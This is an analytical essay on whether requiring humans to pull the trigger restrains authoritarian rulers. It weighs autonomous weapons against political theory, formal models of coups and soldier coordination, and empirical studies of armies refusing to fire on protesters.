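# Human control over lethal force as a check on authoritarian rule

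## The claim that people who must pull the trigger limit rulers

Human control over lethal force is the principle that a person should decide when a weapon kills and should carry out that decision. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have debated it for more than a decade, mostly with war between states in mind. They ask whether a machine can tell a soldier from a farmer, and who is responsible when it cannot. Another argument for the principle concerns what governments do at home. A ruler who wants to kill or terrify opponents needs the security forces (the army, police, intelligence services and official militias) to do it, and their members can refuse. According to the claim, this possibility has always limited how far rulers go, and weapons that find and attack people by themselves would remove the limit.

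The claim is compatible with the long record of soldiers firing on crowds when ordered to. It requires only that soldiers sometimes refuse, and that rulers cannot be sure beforehand whether they will.

### The argument in steps

Set out with its premises numbered, the argument runs more or less as follows.

1. A ruler who wants to kill or terrorise opponents on a large scale needs many people to apply the force.
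2. Some of those people will refuse some of the orders.
3. Rulers anticipate this, and hold back from orders that they would otherwise give.
4. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, remove the need for those people.
5. Therefore, a requirement that a human decide on and execute each use of lethal force preserves the restraint.

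Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about how governments have worked so far. Premise 1 is the safest, since nobody has produced an example of one person carrying out large-scale repression alone. Premise 2 is easy to establish in its weak form, which needs only one example. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites various South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. But the weak form does not help the argument much, because a ruler with ten willing battalions can ignore an eleventh that stays in barracks. The argument depends on how many people refuse and whether they do so at the same time.

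Premise 3 is also empirical, but much harder to test, because rulers seldom leave a record of orders they decided not to give. Besides holding back, nervous rulers pick officers for loyalty, pay them well and set rival forces to watch one another. Such measures are called coup-proofing when they make it harder for the armed forces to overthrow the ruler, and a ruler who is good at them may have less reason for restraint than premise 3 implies.

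Premise 4 is a prediction. Nobody has yet used autonomous weapons to govern a country, and how many people these weapons would replace depends on machines that do not yet exist in the necessary numbers.

The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4 alone. It also requires that a ruler willing to order a massacre will obey a rule about how to carry it out, or that somebody else can enforce the rule. And the people the rule keeps in place must be numerous and able to refuse. If a president personally approved every strike by a thousand armed drones, a human would have decided in each case, but the president would have needed almost nobody else. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes this danger. Amodei's main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army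 without anyone else's cooperation. On this view, the restraint comes from having to persuade many separate people, so a rule that guaranteed only one of them would preserve very little of it.

### One order, from the palace to the square

Suppose a president wants a square cleared of protesters and is prepared to have soldiers shoot them. The order goes to a general, who has to turn it into a plan. This is the first point where it can fail. The general can refuse and resign. A more cautious general can delay it by half a day by asking for the order in writing or for a legal opinion. A general can also call an opposition leader and let the square empty overnight.

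If the general agrees, staff officers choose a unit, draft its instructions and find trucks and ammunition. Each of them has read the order by then and can leak or delay it. The colonel who commands the unit can also refuse, and colonels tend to have better excuses than generals, such as vehicles that will not start, a blocked road or half the men being on leave. Or the colonel may bring the soldiers to the square as instructed but never order them to fire.

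An order to fire reaches the soldiers with the rifles last. A soldier can refuse aloud, which is dangerous, or fire over the crowd's heads, which is hard to prove. Soldiers can also wait to see whether anyone else shoots. They carry phones too, and their footage may reach other countries within an hour.

All of these count as refusals, which here means a person's failure, open or concealed, to carry out an order to use force. Defection is a broader term that covers any withdrawal of support from a government by its security forces, from deliberate slowness to changing sides. A refusal has much more effect when it comes from higher in the chain of command. A general who refuses stops everyone below until the president finds another general, while a private who refuses withholds only one rifle unless others follow. The South Korean refusals came from commanders, and Forethought judges that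 they probably prevented something worse.

An autonomous weapon removes people from the bottom of the chain of command. A ruler no longer needs the soldiers in the square, and may not need their colonel. Somebody must still describe the target, load the machines and launch them, and technicians must keep them working, so some people can still refuse.

### Deciding, executing and supervising

Using lethal force involves deciding that a particular target is to die and performing the act that kills. In a firing squad, the officer decides and the soldiers shoot, and either can prevent the killing by refusing. A police officer who shoots someone in the street does both. A rule could require human control over the decision alone. A human official could then choose the victims and have machines kill them, so there would no longer be soldiers or police who could refuse to shoot.

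The definition of an autonomous weapon used in premise 4 is close to the official American one. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes the 2012 wording, a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" after activation. The 2023 policy drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so little has changed. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention, describes systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It adds that a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. This matters for the present argument because an officer who instructs a swarm to attack anyone who enters the square after ten o'clock has set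 parameters without choosing anyone in particular. As the Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026, such an operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Usage outside these documents is looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the term has no settled meaning and that writers routinely confuse it with "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" systems.

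Approving each attack is also different from supervising a weapon. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the weapon is still autonomous. An operator who would rather not take part in a killing can prevent it under the first arrangement by doing nothing, and can easily blame a frozen screen or an unclear picture. Under the second, doing nothing lets the attack go ahead. To stop it, the operator must press a button against the ruler's evident wishes, perhaps within seconds, and the system will probably log it. Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, said in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) that the debate began with people in the loop and has "retreated" to people on it.

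A person can fit either phrase without understanding what is going on. Someone who approves two hundred targets in an hour is in the loop but seems to control little. The more demanding standard of meaningful human control therefore requires a person to understand and govern a use of force, not merely start it, though states and authors define the standard differently. Many of its defenders are worried about the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes an unlawful death and nobody can fairly be held responsible. That worry concerns what happens after a killing, while the argument about rulers concerns whether the killing takes place.

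Many drones are not autonomous weapons. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large uncrewed American aircraft, has a pilot and a sensor operator who sit at consoles on the ground, watch the target on video and launch the missile. Their distance from danger may make firing easier, but the missile does not launch unless they act. A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles until it has a target. With the Switchblade 300, an American model launched from a tube, a soldier watches the camera feed, picks the target and can call off the dive. Other loitering munitions home in on radar signals without further approval, and those are autonomous. A label such as "drone" or "loitering munition" therefore does not show whether a weapon is autonomous. Nor does the fact that a rule on autonomous weapons covers it, since the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also covers remotely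 operated armed platforms.

### From voluntary servitude to robot soldiers

The first three premises are much older than the machines. Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in about 1552, while still a student. He rejects the idea that guards and weapons keep a tyrant safe, noting that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. He argues that tyrants stay in power because many people profit from their rule. Five or six favourites share the plunder, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand hold provinces and finances under the six hundred, and so on down to millions. Political scientists now use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power, and the upper levels of La Boétie's hierarchy are an early description of one.

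La Boétie's *Discourse* supports premise 1 but is harder to reconcile with premise 2. The tyrant it describes depends on others, but they do not refuse him. They try to guess what he wants before he asks, and his guards put up with ill treatment as long as they can pass it on to people who cannot defend themselves. La Boétie hoped that the population at large would disobey, but he seems to have expected little disobedience from the armed guards.

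Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have only opinion to support them, because force is always on the side of the governed. He thought this was true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he must have led his mamelukes or his praetorian guard, the soldiers he relied on, "like men, by their opinion". So a despot needs the consent of the people who hold the weapons, even if he can do without most other people's. It is enough for these guards to believe that the government serves their interests. Their opinion need not be humane, and they may willingly obey a cruel order.

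Hume also explains why fear alone cannot found a government. A tyrant's own bodily force reaches only a short way, and any power he has beyond that depends on what others think. If premise 4 is right, autonomous weapons would invalidate this step of the argument, because one man's force would then reach as far as his machines.

In *On Violence* (1970), the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguishes power, which belongs to a group of people acting together, from violence, which relies on implements. She argues that governments have always had vastly better implements than their subjects, so improvements in weaponry make hardly any difference to the chances of a revolution. The outcome depends on whether the army and the police are prepared to use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the arms changed hands within hours. Arendt also argues that no government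 has ever rested on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. In her view, only robot soldiers could change this, because they would eliminate the human factor and "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

Arendt hedges her claim with both "could" and "conceivably". An earlier magazine version, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), has almost the same sentence and quotes a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, this has not happened, which is a reason to be wary of dates attached to premise 4, though not necessarily of the premise itself. Arendt also did not think that dependence on human soldiers guarantees mercy. She writes that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia instead of England, the result would have been massacre and submission.

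Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the argument into the debate on autonomous weapons, warning that emotionless robots would let dictators crack down on their people without fear that their troops would turn on them. Heather Roff devoted a 2016 essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva to the idea, arguing that automated repression could free a leader from the need to keep a winning coalition content. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extended the worry to established democracies, where a small group with loyal machines might seize power without recruiting human supporters.

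The claim became a matter of public dispute in 2026. Salon reported that February that Amodei had told an interviewer that constitutional protections in the military depend on humans who would, one hopes, "disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons may not offer the same protection. Anthropic was by then refusing a Pentagon demand to lift its limits on such weapons and on mass domestic surveillance. That conflict was still before the courts in September, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) shows. The company's formal case on weapons, however, rested mostly on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that present AI systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but grants that such weapons may prove critical to national defence.

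## Why rulers depend on the people who carry their weapons

La Boétie and Hume argued that a tyrant depends on supporters, but they did not work out how many he needs, what he must give them or when they will leave. Political scientists have since modeled all three questions. The models mostly support premise 1, that large-scale repression takes many people. Whether those people restrain the ruler depends on how easily he can replace them and on what each expects the others to do.

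### The price of a supporter

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) sets out what is now known as selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is the larger set of people who have some chance of joining the winning coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of only 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it included nearly every citizen, because almost anyone had a remote chance of rising to prominence. Some winning coalitions consist largely of armed men. Saddam Hussein relied on the Republican Guard and his own clan, and King Leopold relied on the Force Publique to plunder the Congo.

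Leaders keep these people loyal with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as business privileges or permission to take bribes, go only to members of the coalition. Public goods, such as national defence, the rule of law and individual liberties, reach everyone.

The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides, has a simple version of the mathematics. The selectorate has S members, the winning coalition has W, and the government has a budget R. The leader offers each coalition member private goods worth x_L and public goods worth g_L. A challenger offers x_C and g_C. A member who stays with the leader receives both parts of the leader's offer. A member who defects will enjoy the challenger's public goods for certain, but will receive the private goods only if the challenger includes him in the new coalition. The challenger cannot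 credibly promise that, and everyone in the selectorate has the same chance, W/S. So the member stays as long as

x_L + g_L ≥ (W/S) × x_C + g_C.

Suppose both sides offer only private goods. The challenger can promise each supporter at most R/W, but each has only a W/S chance of receiving it, so the promise is worth at most R/S. The leader therefore has to pay each coalition member R/S, or (W/S) × R in total, and can keep the rest.

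Suppose a ruler has a budget of $100 million and depends on a coalition of 1,000 people drawn from a selectorate of 100,000. A rival could promise each supporter $100,000, but a defector would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being included. The offer is therefore worth $1,000 on average, and the ruler can match it by paying each member that amount, or $1 million in total. If the selectorate had only 2,000 members, a defector's chance would be 1 in 2, and the ruler would have to pay each member $50,000, which would take half the budget.

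A ruler can therefore depend entirely on a group while each of its members has very little leverage, because many other people would like to join. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the result a norm of loyalty, and they expect it to be strongest where the coalition is small and the selectorate large, as in a dictatorship that holds rigged elections. This is a problem for premise 2, because a guardsman whom the ruler can quickly replace has a strong reason to obey any order.

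In this theory, the size of the coalition is what restrains a leader. In the Chicago version, a leader provides a public good only if it costs less than it is worth to the coalition, no matter how much it would be worth to everyone else. Freedom from being shot by the police is one such good. A leader who needs millions of voters has to provide it because many of them might otherwise be among the victims, but one who needs only a thousand officers can protect just them and their families. If machines reduced the number of officers needed, the leader would pay less for loyalty and have to protect fewer people. Heather Roff suggests in an essay on Duck of Minerva that a ruler with such machines might even intimidate the remaining coalition instead of paying it.

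### Guards who can remove the ruler

A coalition member who commands a tank division can do more than withdraw support, a difference the simple model leaves out. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can build the force and risk a coup, or keep it weak and risk defeat by somebody else. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by Milan Svolik cited in McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015).

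The usual inference is that the greater the threat a ruler faces, the stronger the army he needs and the likelier a coup becomes. McMahon and Slantchev think that this inference is mistaken, because a general who seizes the palace also inherits the enemy at the gates. In their model the general first decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is left in charge then has to fight the threat. Let b be the value of the general's present position, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1 and death or prison is worth 0. Let c be the cost of attempting a coup, s the probability that it succeeds and q the probability that the army then defeats the threat. Loyalty is worth bq to the general and a coup is worth sq − c, so he stays loyal as long as

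bq ≥ sq − c.

Suppose that b is 0.25 and c is 0.3 in McMahon and Slantchev's model, values they use in their illustrations, and that the army is four times as strong as the ruler's personal defences. A coup then succeeds with probability 0.8. If the enemy is only as strong as those defences, the army also beats it with probability 0.8. Loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup is worth 0.34, so the general rebels. If the enemy is as strong as the army, the chance of victory drops to 0.5. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so the general stays loyal even though the army's strength hasn't changed.

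In this model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can therefore always avoid a coup, if necessary by giving the army less than it needs to win. A ruler who knows less about the threat than his general does may misjudge it. If he underestimates the threat, the army stays loyal but is too weak to meet it. If he overestimates it, he equips an army that has little to fear from anyone but him, and so has less reason to stay loyal. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, causes disloyalty. Appendix C to their article adds that if an enemy keeps the army loyal, defeating that enemy may be dangerous, so a ruler may prefer to have lasting rivals.

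McMahon and Slantchev count any threat from outside the government, foreign or domestic, and assume that a general who fails to defeat it ends up with nothing. That is plausible for an invasion, or for revolutionaries who shoot officers, but much less plausible for protesters who want an election and would leave the army as it is. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, builds a theory on this difference. An army can betray a ruler by overthrowing him or by declining to stop an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, and if it expects to, it has little reason to save the ruler. Paine finds that only radical movements that threaten the whole elite make a competent army loyal.

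Standing aside in this way is a refusal, even when the motive is not mercy. Generals who keep their troops in barracks to protect their own pensions restrain the ruler as effectively as generals with moral objections, at least while the protesters seem unlikely to threaten those pensions. Some rulers face this problem less than others. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that leaders who won power through a long rebellion can credibly share it with the commanders who fought beside them, which makes those commanders less dangerous.

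### What each soldier expects of the others

Both of these theories deal with people important enough to bargain with the ruler, but the soldiers in the square are not bargaining with anyone. In *Following orders*, published by OpenGlobalRights, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu describes the position of a soldier whose unit has been ordered to fire on a large protest. If the unit fires, the government will probably survive and punish any soldier who held back. If the unit refuses, the government may fall, and a soldier who fired may stand trial under the next one. Soldiers may therefore do what they expect the rest of the unit to do, even if that means firing when they think the order is wrong or refusing when they have no objection to it.

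Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. It has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone obeys and one in which everyone refuses. The same soldiers with the same opinions could produce either, depending on what they expect each other to do.

A little algebra shows where conscience comes in. Suppose that a soldier who refuses while the others fire suffers a punishment P, and that a soldier who fires while the others refuse suffers a penalty J under the new government. Firing also costs the soldier some amount k in guilt, whatever the others do. If the soldier thinks that the others will refuse with probability r, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − r)P and firing has an expected cost of k + rJ. The soldier refuses when

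r > (P − k) / (P + J).

With P at 10 and J at 5, a soldier with no conscience will refuse only if he thinks it at least 67 per cent likely that the others will refuse too. That threshold falls to 60 per cent when k is 1 and to 40 per cent when k is 4. Guilt therefore makes refusal easier, but for most values of k the soldier's choice still depends on what he expects the others to do. Even one with a fairly strong conscience fires if he is sure that the rest will. A soldier refuses regardless of the others only when k exceeds P, so that firing is worse for him than the punishment for refusing. Such people are presumably rare, but they matter a good deal in what follows.

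Expectations depend on what people know and on what they think others know. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model a government whose opponents decide whether to rebel while its supporters decide whether to stay or desert. In their model, supporters stay only if the government seems likely enough to survive, which depends partly on how many of them stay. Public news then has a larger effect than its content warrants, because everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too. An officer who knows that a broadcast about mutinies is exaggerated may desert anyway, because less informed people will believe it and act on it. For the same reason, a ruler cannot steady the army just by telling officers privately that all is well, because the opponents would have to believe it too.

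### Scattered refusal and spreading refusal

Two invented examples show how much depends on whether soldiers react to one another.

In a hypothetical case, a ruler sends 1,000 soldiers to clear a city, and the operation succeeds if at least 600 obey. Each soldier decides independently and has a 0.3 probability of refusing. On average 700 will obey, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than about 30. The chance that fewer than 600 obey is less than one in a billion, so the massacre almost certainly goes ahead even though about 300 soldiers refuse to take part. If the probability of refusal is 0.45 instead, about 550 obey on average, and the chance that at least 600 obey is less than one in a thousand.

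Refusal can stop this operation, but almost all of the drop in its chance of success occurs as the probability of refusal rises from about 0.37 to 0.43. Below that range, additional refusals make almost no difference to the victims. Above it, the ruler can easily compensate by sending more soldiers. If 45 per cent refuse, he can send 1,200 instead of 1,000. About 660 will then obey, and the operation will almost surely succeed. When soldiers decide independently, the share who refuse varies little, so a ruler who knows roughly how common refusal is can plan for it as he does for sickness or desertion.

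In the second example, soldiers watch one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) uses rioters as its example, but its model covers any choice between two actions whose consequences depend on how many others make the same choice. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he does. If 100 soldiers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the soldier with threshold 0 refuses whatever the others do. The soldier with threshold 1 sees him refuse and does the same. Those two refusals are enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

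If one soldier's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first soldier still refuses, but everyone else now needs to see at least two refusals before joining, so the other 99 obey. A court martial would probably describe the first unit as mutinous and the second as loyal except for one soldier, yet their average thresholds differ by only 0.01. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

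Real soldiers do not have such exact thresholds, and this weakens the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person in the model a small chance of acting too early or too late, and most of the extreme sensitivity disappeared. At one of their noise levels, a soldier who is waiting for two refusals and has seen one has about a 45 per cent chance of refusing anyway, so the gap that stopped the second unit would probably not stop it for long. Randomness can also start a refusal that would otherwise never begin. If all 100 soldiers had a threshold of 1, each would refuse as soon as anyone else did, but in Granovetter's version nobody would refuse first and all of them would fire. With some randomness, somebody is likely to refuse first by accident, especially in a large group.

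Soldiers who see others refuse orders are more likely to refuse too, so a unit can collapse even though few of its members would have refused alone. Mass refusal therefore does not depend on one soldier's temperament. Visible refusal that can spread restrains a ruler far more than scattered individual objections, which restrain him very little. Sending more troops does not solve the ruler's problem, and may make it worse if the new arrivals can see what is happening.

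Disobedience can spread this way only if soldiers have enough time and are in contact with one another. A volley takes seconds, so they have to learn of one another's intentions before the order to fire or during a confrontation that lasts for hours or days. Granovetter's example also assumes that everyone can see everyone else, whereas a soldier in a sealed vehicle may know only what he hears over the radio. Rulers seem to understand this. Lupu points to Saddam Hussein's multiple layers of security forces and to a housing complex near Damascus that Bashar al-Assad built for military officers, both of which make it harder for news of disobedience to travel.

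### Orders that nobody gives

A ruler who orders a massacre and is refused is worse off than one who never gave the order, because everyone has now seen that the army will not shoot. Suppose that clearing a square of protesters is worth 1 to the ruler, leaving them alone is worth 0, and a refused order, which brings down the government, is worth minus 9. He gains on average from giving the order only if the chance that the troops will obey is above 90 per cent, so a chance of refusal just over one in ten is enough to deter him.

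*Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (Dragu and Lupu 2018) formally models how premise 3 is supposed to work. In the model, a leader who expects agents to disobey is less likely to order repression, and agents disobey to the extent that they expect other agents to. Agents face this coordination problem only once dissent is strong enough to threaten the regime, so it does little to deter a ruler from arresting a dozen dissidents. The effect is potentially greatest in regimes between democracy and full autocracy.

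Generals who are willing to order their soldiers to shoot may also hold back because they doubt the soldiers would obey. The soldiers' doubts can then prevent the order without anyone having to refuse it. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, notes that armies whose top officers enjoy wealth and political influence may either repress an uprising or let it proceed, depending partly on how loyal the generals think the lower ranks are. Grewal gives the example of Egypt's army, which abandoned the ruler in 2011 and repressed protesters in 2013.

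The cascade example gives a ruler another reason for caution. He can estimate the proportion of unwilling soldiers and send enough men if each soldier decides independently. But when refusals spread, he has to guess what thousands of soldiers believe about one another, and his informers can hardly report beliefs that will form only just before the shooting starts. A cautious ruler might therefore withhold an order that the army would have obeyed.

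Fear of refusal can restrain rulers, but it also gives them a reason to act early, while a protest is small enough for a few reliable men to break up. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, argue that governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do, and that preventive repression distorts the observed relation between protests and crackdowns. A country may have few protests and no massacres because its ruler fears the army, has already jailed the organisers, or both.

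This check is hard to measure because rulers who expect their troops to refuse may never give the order. In a hypothetical set of 100 confrontations between crowds and governments, the ruler expects refusal in 40 and gives no order. In the other 60 he expects obedience and orders the troops to fire, and they obey 57 times. A researcher who studied only the orders would find that soldiers obey 95 per cent of the time and might conclude that refusal hardly matters, even though the expectation of it prevented 40 shootings.

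It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit reluctant soldiers with every peaceful outcome. That would exaggerate the check, perhaps badly, because nothing in the record of those 40 quiet confrontations shows why the ruler held back. He may have thought that shooting was wrong, or bad for trade. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, note that rulers sometimes permit protest even when they have reliable forces capable of preventing it. In their model, a ruler with the capacity for full repression uses it, but one with more moderate capacity may allow open opposition and accept the risk of conflict.

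Rulers seldom record such decisions, but their spending on keeping soldiers loyal and apart from one another is easier to observe. This spending suggests that they take disloyalty seriously, though much of it may be meant to prevent coups, which rulers would have reason to guard against even if every soldier were willing to fire on a crowd.

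## When soldiers refuse to fire on civilians

When a ruler decides not to give an order, little evidence remains, but armies have also openly refused orders, and political scientists have been counting these cases for nearly two decades. The counts leave little doubt that whole armies, not just scattered soldiers, sometimes decline to save a government. It is harder to establish how much difference this makes, and nobody can reliably predict which armies will refuse.

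### Campaigns with and without defection

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) gives the best-known figures, based on 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most of the campaigns aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Fifty-three per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

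Part of Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that soldiers are less willing to shoot people who are not shooting at them. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in the execution of orders as defections, not ordinary desertion. Such breakdowns accompanied about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Almost half of the nonviolent successes therefore happened without one. Stephan and Chenoweth also tested directly whether nonviolent methods make defection more likely, and found a positive effect that was too small to distinguish from chance.

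In their 2008 article, defection multiplied the number of nonviolent campaigns that succeeded for each one that failed outright by forty-six. They report this as making success forty-six times more likely, but the success rate rises by less. If one campaign succeeds for every ten that fail when the army stays loyal, about 4.6 succeed for every one that fails when it defects, so the success rate rises about ninefold, from 9 to 82 per cent. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. Grewal quotes a more modest figure from their 2011 book of the same title, that major defections make an uprising 60 per cent more likely to succeed. For violent campaigns, they found no significant effect in the 2008 article.

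The sample probably overstates how often protesters succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that a movement crushed by troops on its first day is unlikely to have been named or listed. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) adds nineteenth-century campaigns and some that earlier lists had omitted, and finds that 48 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. The correction is small, but it can only cover recorded campaigns. The missing ones are disproportionately those in which soldiers obeyed, so the data overstate how often soldiers refuse, by an unknown amount.

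Reverse causation is a more serious problem. Soldiers may defect because the government is already losing, in which case its fall causes the defection. Peace Science Digest, summarising research on the structure of security forces, describes them as weighing who is likely to win and whether to "bandwagon" with the uprising. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so a garrison that changed sides after the president fled counts the same as one that forced him to flee. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality.

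An invented example shows how defections could be associated with a campaign's success without contributing to it. Suppose 100 governments face protest campaigns, and whatever their soldiers do, 50 will fall and 50 will survive. The soldiers have a good sense of which will fall, and they defect from 26 of those governments and from only one of the others. If a campaign succeeds when the government falls, the 27 campaigns with defections include 26 successes and one failure, while the other 73 include 24 successes and 49 failures. A researcher would find about 53 times as many successes per failure where soldiers defected, even though no defection changed the outcome.

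The timing of defections does not settle the matter either. In *A long walk to freedom*, Williamson (2018) analysed 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006 and found that defections become less likely the longer a nonviolent campaign lasts. This may be because crowds shrink and soldiers stop worrying about them. Or it may be because weak governments lose their soldiers early, leaving only strong ones to face long campaigns, as one would expect if defection were a symptom of weakness.

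Causation probably runs both ways. In the coordination model, if soldiers believe the government is finished, each has reason to expect the others to refuse orders, and this can bring the government down even if an obedient army would have saved it. The dispute matters less to the people in the square than to political scientists, since those people are spared even if soldiers hold fire only because the president seems finished.

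### What armies did when the police had failed

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied the moment when a ruler has to call on the army. They started with 79 mainly nonviolent campaigns against authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2014, and kept the 40 in which the police and other internal forces had already used considerable violence and failed to contain the protests. The outcomes below come from their list of cases.

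| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force on the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (of 5 with data) |

Armies fired in just under half of the cases, as Iran's forces did again in early 2026, and abandoned the ruler in the rest. The cautious ruler in the earlier example would never give an order that was about as likely to fail as to succeed. But the rulers on this list were desperate and had little to lose. Those who could still be cautious may have made concessions or resigned before reaching that point.

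Rulers whose soldiers obeyed did not necessarily stay in power. Of the 19 whose armies fired, 12 were out of office within a year, usually because their own allies turned on them. In Poland, Politburo colleagues pushed out the communist leader Władysław Gomułka in 1970 after soldiers and police had put down a shipyard workers' revolt. Refusal by soldiers is therefore not the only thing that brings down a violent ruler, but it is the only one of these mechanisms that works before the shooting.

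In all 40 selected cases, the ruler's other forces had already cracked down. Grewal notes that the police regularly agree to repress protests, while armies vary in whether they do. These studies therefore mostly document a check on the use of soldiers.

Croissant and colleagues tested several explanations for why some armies fire. Armies with a bad human rights record, whose officers have most to fear from a new government, fired in 14 of 25 cases, compared with 5 of the 15 others. Where the ruler had filled key military posts with people from his own ethnic group, sect or home region, the army fired in 11 of 17 cases. Armies in military dictatorships fired in 9 of 12. A broad and diverse protest movement ought to make soldiers identify with the protesters, but it made little difference. The movement was diverse in 19 of the 21 cases where the army defected and in 15 of the 19 where it fired.

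None of these factors predicts an army's behaviour well, and with 40 cases some of the differences may be due to chance. This uncertainty partly helps the argument about rulers. Premise 3, that rulers hold back, depends on their doubts about whether soldiers will obey, and this research would leave a ruler with many such doubts.

The East German and Czechoslovak armies stayed in their barracks in 1989, and Croissant and colleagues count both cases as shifts of loyalty. Stephan and Chenoweth use a stricter definition and cite many of that year's European revolutions as examples of success without defection by the security forces.

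### Asking the soldiers in Algeria

During an uprising in Algeria, Grewal asked soldiers what they expected, which an army's conduct alone can't show. The protests, which Algerians call the Hirak, began in February 2019 when President Abdelaziz Bouteflika sought a fifth term, and they continued every Friday for a year. The army abandoned Bouteflika within six weeks. It never fired on the crowds, even after they started chanting that the generals belonged in the dustbin. The same army had killed hundreds of Algerians during the riots of 1988 and had then fought a civil war in which more than 200,000 people died.

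Sending interviewers to barracks would have put them in danger, so Grewal bought Facebook advertisements inviting Algerians to take a survey about politics. Of the 18,744 people who completed it, 3,993 reported military experience. Grewal removed those who did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal, gave no rank, or contradicted themselves, for example by claiming to be both conscripts and officers. Among the 2,235 people who remained, 73.5 per cent expected the military to refuse an order to repress the protesters, 10.5 per cent expected it to agree, and the rest were neutral.

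The question was about the military rather than the respondent, for two reasons. First, few soldiers could safely admit that they planned to disobey or to hurt people. Second, the coordination model depends on what soldiers expect one another to do, which the answers roughly measure.

The 73.5 per cent figure is very rough, because the respondents were not a random sample of the Algerian army. They had internet access, noticed an advertisement and chose to answer a stranger's political questions in the middle of an uprising. An officer devoted to the regime had good reason to ignore the advertisement. Only a third of respondents were on active duty, and former soldiers would not receive an order to fire. Grewal replies that the results do not vary with age, income or education, and that experiments tend to give similar results in convenience and representative samples. The second point is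 fair, but it applies only to the comparisons between groups, and the 73.5 per cent could still be far from the true figure. The generals never ordered the regular army against the crowds, so the prediction was never tested.

The experiment is therefore the stronger part of the study. Grewal randomly assigned 1,659 of the respondents to five groups of about 330. Before answering, four of the groups each read a true statement meant to bring one consideration to mind, and the fifth read nothing.

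- The protesters' chant that "the army and the people are brothers" had no overall effect. Among conscripts it raised expectations of restraint by about 10 percentage points, but among volunteers it lowered them by about 8.
- The opposition's call for democratic control of the armed forces made respondents expect less restraint. The whole effect came from officers, who had privileges to lose.
- Russia's support for the government, together with a reminder that Russia supplies the army's weapons, lowered expectations of restraint by about 7 points.
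- The United Nations' support for the protesters had no effect.

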